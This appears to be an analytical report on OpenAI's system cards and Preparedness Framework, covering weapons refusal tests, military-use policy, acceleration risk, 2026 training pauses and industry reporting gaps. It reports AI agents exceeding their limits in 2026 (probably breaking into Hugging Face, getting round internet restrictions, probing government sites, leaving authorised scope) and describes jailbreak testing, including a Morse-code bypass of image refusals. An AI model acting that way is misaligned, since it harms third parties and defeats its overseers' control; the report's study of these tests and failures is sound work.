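The tests that might still cover guns and explosives are refusal tests, in which OpenAI sends the model a forbidden request and checks whether the reply breaks its rules. The biological tests instead measure how much a model adds to someone's ability. For that, OpenAI has to compare people with and without the model, as it did for GPT-4o, or at least compare the model with experts, as it did for Astra. It tries to use a version that hardly ever refuses, because refusals would hide what the model knows.

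A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A model that refuses every question about explosives may still know a great deal about them, which would help anyone who gets past the refusals. Another model might answer every question but tell an attacker nothing that isn't in a library, and its refusal score would still make it look more dangerous than the first.

In the August 2024 card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that the model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech. It did not refuse harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech. These scores combine different kinds of forbidden content, so a weakness on guns might not show in the average. OpenAI also used a filter to block spoken conversations in which the user asked for violent content.

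OpenAI tested Astra for violence in several ways, and none of the tests is specifically about weapons:

- Difficult conversations modelled on real use, which OpenAI scored by safety category. Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across all its safety evaluations.
- Conversations about violent activities in which no single message reveals what the user intends. The model has to notice the pattern and try to calm the situation. Astra made significant gains.
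- Fixed jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, on violence, biology and cybersecurity. Other models wrote them, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training. Astra refused at high rates.
- Tasks in which the model can take actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra responded more safely to requests for help with planning violent attacks.

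The conversations with hidden intent are a clear improvement on the 2023 examples, because someone planning an attack has little reason to announce it. But "violence" is such a broad label that a model could be good at recognising threats and still help a user find an illegal gun dealer, and a combined score wouldn't show this.

A high score for single replies can also be misleading because users can try repeatedly. If a model refuses 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time and answer others every time, so this figure is only illustrative. OpenAI addressed repeated attempts in another Astra test, in which an automated attacker adjusts its approach over several turns and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe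 help in any attempt. Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

### Should OpenAI test for conventional weapons?

There is a good case for keeping conventional weapons out of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack with guns or ordinary explosives rarely reaches that level. The harm must also be something people couldn't already cause with older tools, and people have carried out shootings and bombings for centuries without language models.

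Information about conventional weapons is also widely available. Kahn told Gaulkin that much of the risk comes from malicious people who exist anyway, and that GPT-4 is "just another tool for them to use". If a model only repeats what is in a shop catalogue or a hunting manual, refusing clearly criminal requests may be proportionate. Stricter rules would inconvenience hunters, historians and novelists.

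But severity per attack is a poor measure of total harm. Guns and ordinary explosives kill far more people in a typical year than unconventional weapons do. A model that made many small attacks slightly easier could do a lot of damage even if none of them was large enough to fall under the framework.

OpenAI's main concern about unconventional weapons in 2023 was quicker access to public information, so the fact that information was already public didn't rule out a risk. The same concern applies to illegal gun sales. OpenAI didn't report whether the websites that the early version of GPT-4 named were real, or whether a search engine would have found them as quickly.

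Information about where to buy an illegal gun could make more of a difference than information about biological weapons, even though a gun is much less destructive. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory equipment and skill, so better information may not get someone far. A person who wants an illegal gun may need little more than money and a seller, and information could help them find the seller.

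ChatGPT now searches the web by default, which strengthens this argument. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies warned in Gaulkin's article that connecting ChatGPT to the internet could create "live shopping lists for weapons". He was thinking mainly of weapons of mass destruction, but such a list would be easier to use for guns.

OpenAI was therefore right not to make conventional weapons a tracked category, but it had less reason not to measure how much its models add to the risk from them. According to the framework, OpenAI's wider safety work covers many harms below the severe level. The company could repeat its 2023 comparison with search engines, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and publish only the time taken and the success rate. If the model added almost nothing, OpenAI would have evidence for relying on refusals. No OpenAI card is confirmed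 to contain such a comparison.

### Military use

OpenAI has dealt with conventional weapons mainly through its usage policies. The Intercept (2024) reported that these policies banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when OpenAI quietly removed the second phrase. The new version told users not to harm themselves or others and gave weapons development as an example of such harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems for "military and warfare"*.

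OpenAI said some national security uses fit its mission. *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools for national security scenarios* (Robson, 2024) quotes a spokesperson who gave the example of cybersecurity tools the company was working on with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The spokesperson said customers still couldn't use OpenAI's tools to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. NBC San Diego reported that Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, also described work with the Defense Department on open-source cybersecurity software.

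Defending computer networks is very different from firing missiles, but the new wording allowed more than network defence. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, pointed out that the military could now use OpenAI's models to help analysts interpret data or to write software. It is hard to say when such work becomes harm to others. For example, using a model to summarise surveillance reports isn't developing a weapon, but an officer might use the summary to choose a target.

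In the 2023 card, OpenAI listed its usage policies among GPT-4's safeguards and said it updated them in response to new risks and new information about how people used its models. The January 2024 change did not come from a new model or test, so someone who read only the system cards would have had no reason to notice it.

Refusal tests don't cover this kind of use either, because OpenAI has agreed to allow the requests an army makes under its contract. To assess the risk, OpenAI would have to report how often a model makes mistakes in military analysis and whether officers catch them. Officers missing those mistakes would be a higher-stakes case of overreliance. It is unconfirmed whether any OpenAI system card discusses military customers or the defence contracts the company has signed since 2024.

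## What happened to acceleration risk and the idea of delaying a release?

OpenAI forecast how launching GPT-4 would affect the AI race, but no later forecast of this kind has been confirmed. It has delayed or paused work on its models several times since, mostly in the summer and autumn of 2026, but its reported reasons were about what the models might do, not about rivals hurrying to catch up. Sam Altman endorsed slowing the whole industry in September 2026, in a public statement rather than a system card.

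### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI defined acceleration risk as the danger that racing between developers lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings more powerful AI sooner. Racing can lower safety standards because a company that spends six extra months on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while most of the benefit of safer AI goes to other people. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described this as a collective action problem, in which every company might prefer a careful industry but none wants to be careful if its rivals aren't.

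OpenAI recruited forecasters and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercialisation of GPT-4's launch would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration. It chose them for their scores in forecasting competitions, where people put probabilities on future events and the organisers later check the answers.

The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration risk. The two that OpenAI named were delaying GPT-4's release by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3, its 2020 model. OpenAI gave no result for commercialisation.

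A forecast of this kind compares two estimates, one with the delay and one without. For example, a forecaster might see a 60% chance that a rival matches GPT-4 within a year if OpenAI launches in March, and a 50% chance if it waits until September. The delay would then reduce that indicator by ten percentage points. These figures are invented because OpenAI published none. It also didn't say what the indicators were, how many forecasters took part or how much they disagreed, so readers can't tell whether a six-month delay would have slowed the race a lot or hardly at all.

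Choosing forecasters by track record is sensible, but a good record is less reassuring here than usual because it comes from competitions in which every question eventually gets an answer. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March, so nobody will ever learn what would have followed a September launch. Readers could still check the forecasts for the March launch against events, which would show whether the method deserves any trust, but only if OpenAI published them.

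The advice to be quiet has some theoretical support. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), presents a mathematical model in which several teams each decide how much safety to give up for speed. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about every team's progress can also increase it, because a team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to give up safety.

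OpenAI doubted that quiet publicity would achieve much, because it had learned from recent launches that the effect is limited when a product makes new abilities easy to use. It almost certainly had ChatGPT in mind. It didn't launch GPT-4 quietly anyway. In its launch post, *GPT-4*, the company advertised "human-level performance" on professional exams. It said the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

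The Acceleration section also covers an evaluation of GPT-4's effect on international stability. OpenAI concluded that the most likely effect would be more demand for competing products in other countries. It also identified many conditions that can speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, scientists passing on unwritten know-how, and existing export control agreements. It didn't explain how export controls would speed up development. Presumably a country that can't import a technology has more reason to build its own.

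Outsiders can observe demand for rival products but will struggle to trace it to one release. For example, Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot two days after GPT-4 came out, but it had announced the product in February, so ChatGPT is more likely than GPT-4 to have prompted it.

### Eight months or six?

OpenAI wrote that acceleration risk was one reason it had spent months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. An early text of the card gives the period as eight months. *GPT 4*, a reference page about the model, quotes this wording and takes it to mean August 2022 to March 2023. A later text gives six months and adds a footnote that some safety work, such as tests of earlier versions of the model, began even earlier.

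OpenAI submitted the technical report to arXiv, a public archive of research papers, on 15 March 2023. It replaced the file on 16 March, 27 March and 19 December 2023, and on 1 and 4 March 2024. It is unconfirmed which replacement changed the number. The text with "six months" also thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer, for finding that GPT-4 sometimes allowed image requests in Morse code that it refused in English. DALL·E 3, which made the images, was released in autumn 2023, so OpenAI was still editing the card at least half a year after GPT-4's launch. The number could have changed then or in the first two weeks after the launch.

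OpenAI had already used the shorter figure in the launch post for the time it spent "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, and Willison (2023) quoted the sentence the same day in *Tuesday, 14th March 2023*. OpenAI may have revised the figure simply to make the two documents agree.

Eight months and six months are both defensible figures. OpenAI had been working on GPT-4 and its launch plan since early August, a little over seven months before the March release. Counting August and March as whole months gives eight. Six months would mean a start in mid-September, with the earlier work moved to the footnote.

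The difference matters mainly for judging the delay the forecasters considered. Waiting another six months would have doubled a six-month period but lengthened an eight-month one by only three-quarters. Neither number measures how long OpenAI held GPT-4 back because of the race, since it needed some of that time for training and testing anyway. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic, pointed out that a company could wait twelve months and describe all twelve as evaluation and improvement.

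OpenAI also spent part of the months before launch on versions other than the one it released. It ran its internal adversarial tests of GPT-4-launch on 10 March, four days before the release, although it had tested several similar versions earlier.

Some of the public was already using GPT-4 by then. Microsoft confirmed on launch day that its new Bing chatbot, available to testers since early February, ran on an early version of the model. When Microsoft presented the chatbot, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. The effect of commercialisation on racing therefore already mattered in practice when OpenAI published the card, which makes the missing forecast more frustrating.

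### The case for and against waiting

The biggest gap in OpenAI's reasoning also came up in the LessWrong discussion. OpenAI explained why quieter publicity might not work but gave no reason for rejecting the delay. The commenter guessed that six more months would have added little after such a long wait. That is possible, but the forecasters were predicting the effect of a further six months, so they had presumably accounted for the earlier wait.

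The card's chapter on deployment gives a better argument for releasing GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that the release balanced reducing risk, allowing beneficial uses and learning from deployment. Millions of users find problems that 50 experts miss, and a company doesn't learn about those problems if it keeps its model private. OpenAI had also argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which it published in February 2023, that society adapts better to a series of smaller steps than to a sudden jump.

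These benefits are real, but they don't determine how large or how public a release should be. OpenAI could have learned a lot from a longer limited trial, as it had with DALL·E 2. To justify launching in March rather than later, it would have had to weigh the value of learning earlier against the extra acceleration. Nobody outside the company can make that comparison without effect sizes.

The forecasters expected a delay to reduce acceleration overall, but a company might also reasonably fear that waiting would only give the lead to someone less careful. If a rival had launched an equally capable model in May, OpenAI would have lost customers and the race would have started anyway. Perhaps the forecasters thought no rival was close enough to do this, or that the benefits of a delay outweighed the risk.

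The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, predicts in its summary of the card that states and other laboratories will speed up their own work and probably neglect safety in the rush. On 22 March 2023 it published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

The pause proposed in the letter was as long as the delay OpenAI's forecasters had considered, but it would have applied to all the leading laboratories. A company can delay its own product without anyone's agreement, though it may lose ground by doing so. A joint pause would prevent any laboratory from falling behind, but somebody would have to negotiate it and check that everyone complied. Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not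 training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time.

### The card as a signal to rivals

A system card can itself affect a race if it convinces other developers that its publisher is serious about safety. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined the GPT-4 card from this angle. Helen Toner was then also a member of OpenAI's board.

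The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions whose sender pays a political, reputational or financial price for backing down. It describes four ways of making a signal costly:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test AI models.
- Sunk costs are part of the price from the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, for example through continuing verification of an AI system.
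- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, as with an investment in models that are easier to interpret.

Imbrie and colleagues thought the card had been well received by researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks, but had worked less well as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They blamed OpenAI's other actions, above all the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. Competitors had responded to ChatGPT by speeding up or bypassing their internal reviews. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to release products faster.

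Imbrie and colleagues contrasted this with the decision by Anthropic, a rival laboratory, to keep its chatbot Claude off the market until another company released a similarly capable product. They considered that a costly signal of restraint because Anthropic gave up a chance to be first. Publishing a candid card also has a downside, since it gives critics material, but OpenAI could do that and still launch when it wanted.

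ChatGPT is also the best evidence that a release can set off a race even when its model is no more capable than existing ones. It ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI customers were already using widely. Safety tests comparing ChatGPT's model with existing ones would have revealed little to worry about, because the main change was that anyone could talk to it in a browser.

This limits what later safety findings can show about acceleration. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI reported finding no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. Even if that is correct, competitors might still have rushed to match the company's largest model.

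Altman objected to the CSET paper. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that he had told colleagues any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. He had also told Toner that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI, particularly while the U.S. Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. The dispute contributed to the breakdown between Altman and the board, which dismissed him that month and reinstated him within days.

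A chief executive can fairly ask directors to raise their criticisms privately first. But Altman's reported objection was about the paper's effect on OpenAI, not the argument that ChatGPT had pushed rivals into cutting corners.

### The promised estimates

OpenAI called its method for forecasting acceleration "still experimental" and said it was developing more reliable estimates. No publication of those estimates has been confirmed. The list of subjects for further research at the end of the GPT-4o card includes self-improvement and scheming, but not racing or the timing of releases.

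The closest thing to a follow-up is *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper on international stability by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues. It came out of a workshop run by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Shoker had worked on the GPT-4 weapons tests. Confidence-building measures date from the Cold War, when governments used them to reduce hostility and prevent misunderstandings from turning into conflict.

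The participants identified six confidence-building measures that could apply to AI: crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, model and system cards, marking the origin of AI-generated content, joint red teaming and tabletop exercises, and sharing datasets and evaluations. System cards are included because a government that knows what a foreign model can do is less likely to overestimate the danger.

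These proposals could make a race less dangerous, but the workshop participants didn't estimate how much any release speeds one up. The paper also isn't about a particular model, so it doesn't inform people about a release.

The workshop favoured telling rivals more, which conflicts with the theory behind quiet publicity. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more information about progress makes racing worse. Both can be right if they concern different kinds of information. Details of a company's safeguards may reassure a competitor, but scores showing that the company is slightly ahead may alarm it. A typical system card contains both, so its overall effect on racing is hard to guess.

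### Faster research is a different risk

The AI self-improvement category in later cards doesn't continue the Acceleration section, as its thresholds in the 2025 Preparedness Framework show. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research, or if, for several months in a row, it has made a model generation's worth of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

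The two subjects already overlapped in 2023. In the section on economic impacts, OpenAI wrote that AI might speed up technological development, especially of better AI, and referred readers to the Acceleration section, which doesn't discuss models doing research.

OpenAI can test a model for self-improvement before announcing it, by giving it research tasks and scoring the results, but such tests can't show what rivals believe, how far behind they are or whether their investors will panic.

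The risks can reinforce each other. A laboratory that speeds up its research with its own model may pull ahead, and competitors that notice have more reason to hurry. From a card that reports only the research scores, readers would learn how powerful the tool is, but not whether announcing it is likely to make other laboratories cut their testing.

In 2023, OpenAI counted faster AI timelines among the harms of racing. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a researcher would probably bring more powerful AI sooner, which the 2023 definition treated as a danger whoever caused it, though OpenAI might argue that it can pursue faster research safely.

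OpenAI's rule for releasing models in August 2024 did not consider these effects. In the scorecard published with GPT-4o, OpenAI said it could deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those rated "high" or below. A model with low scores in every category would qualify for release even if releasing it was certain to start a race.

### When a rival is ahead

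In a footnote to the Acceleration section, OpenAI quoted its one older commitment about competition, from its 2018 Charter. The Charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans.

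This promise has little bearing on an ordinary launch because it applies only when another developer is close to building AGI first. It therefore required nothing of OpenAI in March 2023, when OpenAI was widely seen as the leader. OpenAI would also have to accept that the competitor was safety-conscious, that its chance of success had passed 50%, and that the terms of an agreement were right. There is no confirmed case of OpenAI applying the clause.

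The 2025 Preparedness Framework instead lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities of that kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

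The reasoning has some force. If anyone can get dangerous biological advice from a rival's model, a strict filter in ChatGPT may annoy legitimate scientists while barely slowing an attacker. The conditions are stricter than the popular summary that OpenAI will drop its standards if others do.

But the rule comes close to describing the decline in standards that OpenAI warned about in 2023. Staying stronger than the most careless developer is easy, so the protection depends mostly on the judgement about overall risk. That test gets easier to pass as the world gets more dangerous, because each additional unsafe model adds less to what is already available. If several companies followed the same rule, each could justify lowering its standards slightly after the last one did, and they could all end up with standards far below where any of them started.

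The framework covers what OpenAI should do after a rival's release, but not how rivals might react to OpenAI's own releases, which the GPT-4 forecasters considered. A complete policy on racing would need to cover both. There is no confirmed use of the rival provision so far.

Reports of shorter testing suggest that competition was already affecting OpenAI's standards. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to assess new models, when they had previously had several months. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

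Automation is a fair explanation for part of the change, since a program can run thousands of prompts overnight. It helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for, which were the kind the GPT-4 tester described. A short test of a final version also isn't new, because OpenAI spent months on GPT-4 as a whole but had the launch version for only days. A comparison with 2023 should therefore consider how much time testers had with earlier versions that were nearly as capable.

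### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or postponed more work in August and September 2026 than at any earlier time on record. The first steps came after it found that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The table lists each step and the reported reason, based on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and reports that year by Reuters, Axios, the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press.

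| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Reported reason or background |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant for deployment | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same review of safeguards |
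| By 25 September | Other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent got round internet restrictions (Press Trust of India), or agents had probed American government sites (Associated Press) |
| Reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

None of the reported reasons is about the effect on other developers. OpenAI said it would resume the training it stopped in September once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the condition for resuming was also about its own models.

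The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is closest to what the forecasters considered in 2023, because it concerned a public release that competitors would have seen. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to safety concerns. Whatever the motive, delaying the model may slow the race, but it could also speed it up if a competitor treats the delay as a chance to catch up. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of either effect.

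OpenAI may have discussed competition in private, but other laboratories can only follow the reasons they know about. If OpenAI says it stopped because an agent escaped its restrictions, a rival whose agents have behaved well has no reason to stop. But if OpenAI said it was waiting because a launch would make everyone rush, that reason might apply to every laboratory.

Altman came closer to that second argument in September. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

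This statement agrees with much of what OpenAI wrote about racing in 2023, and goes further by treating speed as a problem for the whole industry. But Anthropic had committed on its own only to embedded evaluators. They can check whether a model is safe and whether a company follows its own rules, but they don't decide how fast the industry moves. Coordination on pace was a separate proposal.

In CSET's terms, Altman's pledge mostly ties OpenAI's hands, because breaking a public promise would embarrass the company. Once evaluators are inside and can report what they find, the arrangement would also have continuing costs, making it more convincing. A delay made explicitly to slow the race would cost OpenAI revenue from the first day, so rivals would have more reason to believe it. No OpenAI system card is confirmed to give this reason for the timing of a launch, apart from the GPT-4 card's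 statement that acceleration was "one of the reasons" for its months of safety work.

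## Why did the cards narrow, and did any promise or law require otherwise?

As far as is known, OpenAI has not explained why it cut back the societal-risk sections, so any answer is partly inference. The best-supported explanation is that from December 2023 it organised its safety testing around severe risks it could measure before a launch, and most of the topics covered in 2023 don't fit that description. Faster releases, reliance on older cards and the departure of policy researchers may also have contributed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House to report on societal risks, but the promise was voluntary and loosely worded, and the laws now in force are mainly about catastrophes.

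### A framework for severe risks

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework nine months after the GPT-4 card and limited it to catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. It described the framework's four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. OpenAI also called the framework just one piece of its safety work, alongside efforts on bias, hallucination and misuse, so it wasn't presenting the framework as a replacement for the rest of the card.

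In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI gave five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk must meet all of them:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: people couldn't already cause the harm on that scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021.
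- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

No OpenAI assessment of the GPT-4 topics against these criteria is confirmed, apart from the ones on weapons. The table gives the likely results.

| Topic in the GPT-4 card | Likely result under the 2025 criteria |
|---|---|
| Overreliance | Fails on speed, since skills decline over years and people can relearn them, and probably on severity |
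| Privacy | Fails on severity in most cases |
| Economic impacts | Fails on speed, since jobs usually disappear gradually and governments can respond |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Passes, and OpenAI tracks them |
| Conventional weapons | Fails on severity and novelty |
| Acceleration risk | Fails on measurability, since no test of a model shows how rivals will react |

Economic impacts also fail the criteria, although they could pass the test of severity. Americans earn more than ten trillion dollars a year in wages, so a 3% fall would cost workers hundreds of billions. An economist might object that this isn't "damage" if employers gain the same amount. But even if OpenAI counted it as damage, the last criterion would probably exclude a slow decline in wages, however large.

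OpenAI has good reason to treat sudden harms differently. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, withdrawing the model won't undo the damage, whereas a company that notices a slow problem has time to act. But someone has to be watching for the slow problem, and the framework doesn't give anyone that job. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi makes the related objection that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

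The framework can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI was already using it in August 2024, when it published the GPT-4o card with a chapter on societal impacts. OpenAI dropped the promise of such a discussion from the introduction to the GPT-4.5 card in February 2025, two months before it published the five criteria.

The framework gave OpenAI a list of things it had to publish. In the 2025 version, the list includes the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category, its reasoning for the decision to deploy, and any other decisive context about the model. OpenAI must also describe the safeguards for models above a "High" threshold. It is documented that OpenAI set these priorities, but it is an inference that they crowded out everything else. The inference is plausible because a team short of time will finish the required parts first.

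### What the removal of persuasion shows

Persuasion wasn't one of the five societal-risk sections, but OpenAI did explain why it stopped tracking persuasion. The first framework included it as a category, with a "critical" level for content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. It was the only category in which GPT-4o scored above "low". OpenAI found that the model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers. The model did better in three of twelve cases, which was just enough for a "medium" rating.

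Eight months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It argued that the risk didn't meet its criteria and that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that experts were divided over the decision.

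OpenAI's point about society-wide solutions was reasonable. Labels that mark content as AI-generated, for example, are of little use unless many companies adopt them. But none of the measures on OpenAI's list gives the public a score before a model launches. Investigators usually start after someone has misused a model, and a rule against manipulation doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if it broke the rule.

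thezvi accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but didn't think this let OpenAI off the hook. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* also criticises the company for not keeping persuasion even as a research category. This is a fair complaint, because OpenAI created the research categories partly for risks that it can't yet measure rigorously.

OpenAI could make the same argument about jobs or an AI race, since no single company can solve either, but it isn't known to have done so. The persuasion decision is still the closest thing to a documented reason for the missing sections. It suggests that OpenAI sees the need for a wider response as a reason to handle a risk outside its launch tests.

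A related risk later returned to OpenAI's documents through regulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal obligations, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk areas, alongside cyberattacks, unconventional weapons and loss of control. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's recent system cards include a test for manipulation.

OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework again in 2026. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) reported that the rewrite came after Astra approached a critical level of hacking ability. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the existing framework dates from 2023, and that OpenAI was also strengthening its monitoring and adding alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI's *Path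 to Astra*, published on 1 September, still links to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

Nothing yet suggests that the rewrite will bring back the societal topics. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, has headings on containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them inside the company, protecting against misuse after release, and responding to incidents. None is about work, dependence on AI or competition between laboratories.

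### Faster releases and references to older cards

One of OpenAI's four reasons for revising the framework in 2025 was more frequent releases. Advances in reasoning let the company improve models with less new training, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up. Experts would do occasional "deep dives" to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things. In the announcement, OpenAI named six releases for which it had published findings, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. It published the GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 system cards less than seven months apart.

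This documents why OpenAI automated its tests for severe risks. The same pressure may also have shortened the societal sections. This is an inference, but a plausible one, because a computer can rerun a refusal test overnight but can't interview employers. Speed still isn't a very good excuse, because AI's effect on jobs doesn't change much in six weeks. OpenAI could have written one careful section a year and linked to it from each card, and it already did something similar with its deep dives.

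OpenAI did refer readers to older cards, but for a different purpose. The GPT-4o card concentrates on the risks that speech introduced and relies on the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards for text and images. For forbidden text, a footnote refers readers to two sections of the GPT-4 card. This practice is well documented, and it avoids repeating the same account of refusal training.

The GPT-4 card has no figures for jobs affected or errors missed, though, so it offers no baseline for economic impacts or overreliance. OpenAI also didn't explain which risks it had checked before reporting that text and images posed no new ones. It may have considered the economic effects of a cheaper model and found nothing new, or it may not have considered them at all.

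Cards that report only what has changed can also miss small increases that add up. OpenAI's 2021 baseline solves this problem for biological weapons. OpenAI could use fixed baselines for other topics, such as how often people caught errors in their work before they had ChatGPT.

### The departure of policy researchers

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024, when the company disbanded his team. He had worked on acceleration risk long before the GPT-4 card, co-writing a 2019 paper on why competing AI companies might neglect safety.

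Brundage explained his decision in his Substack newsletter. He wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, and people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits on publishing and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be more independent and felt he had done much of what he set out to do at the company.

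His remarks are good evidence that publishing policy research at OpenAI had become harder, but they don't mention the system cards. The dates are consistent with his departure having affected the cards, since OpenAI published the GPT-4o card two months before he left and the GPT-4.5 card four months after. But OpenAI's releases were also speeding up in that period, and two cards are too few to separate the causes.

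A shortage of experts is also a poor explanation for the lack of economic findings. OpenAI has kept its own economists and published much of their work, despite the dispute over what they were free to release, so someone at the company could have written a page for the card.

### Other developers report little too

Other companies besides OpenAI also report little about social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. They presented the study in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

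They scored each release report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A report got 0 if it had no evaluation of the subject and 1 for a vague mention, such as a sentence saying that the developer checks for a problem. It got 2 for concrete results without much detail on the method, and 3 if readers could properly understand how the developer had done the evaluation. The scale differed slightly for environmental and financial costs. The table shows average scores for OpenAI's 17 models and for the whole industry, excluding universities, nonprofits and governments.

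| Subject | OpenAI | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| Privacy and data protection | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Financial costs | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Overall | 0.74 | 0.56 |

OpenAI scored above the industry average overall, but below Google (1.30) and Meta (1.18). Anthropic scored 0.51 and xAI scored zero on everything. OpenAI's privacy score is 8 points out of a possible 51 across its 17 models. The study defines privacy mainly as the risk that a model memorises or leaks personal information. OpenAI has published very little about that, though it has reported how often its models refuse to identify a voice.

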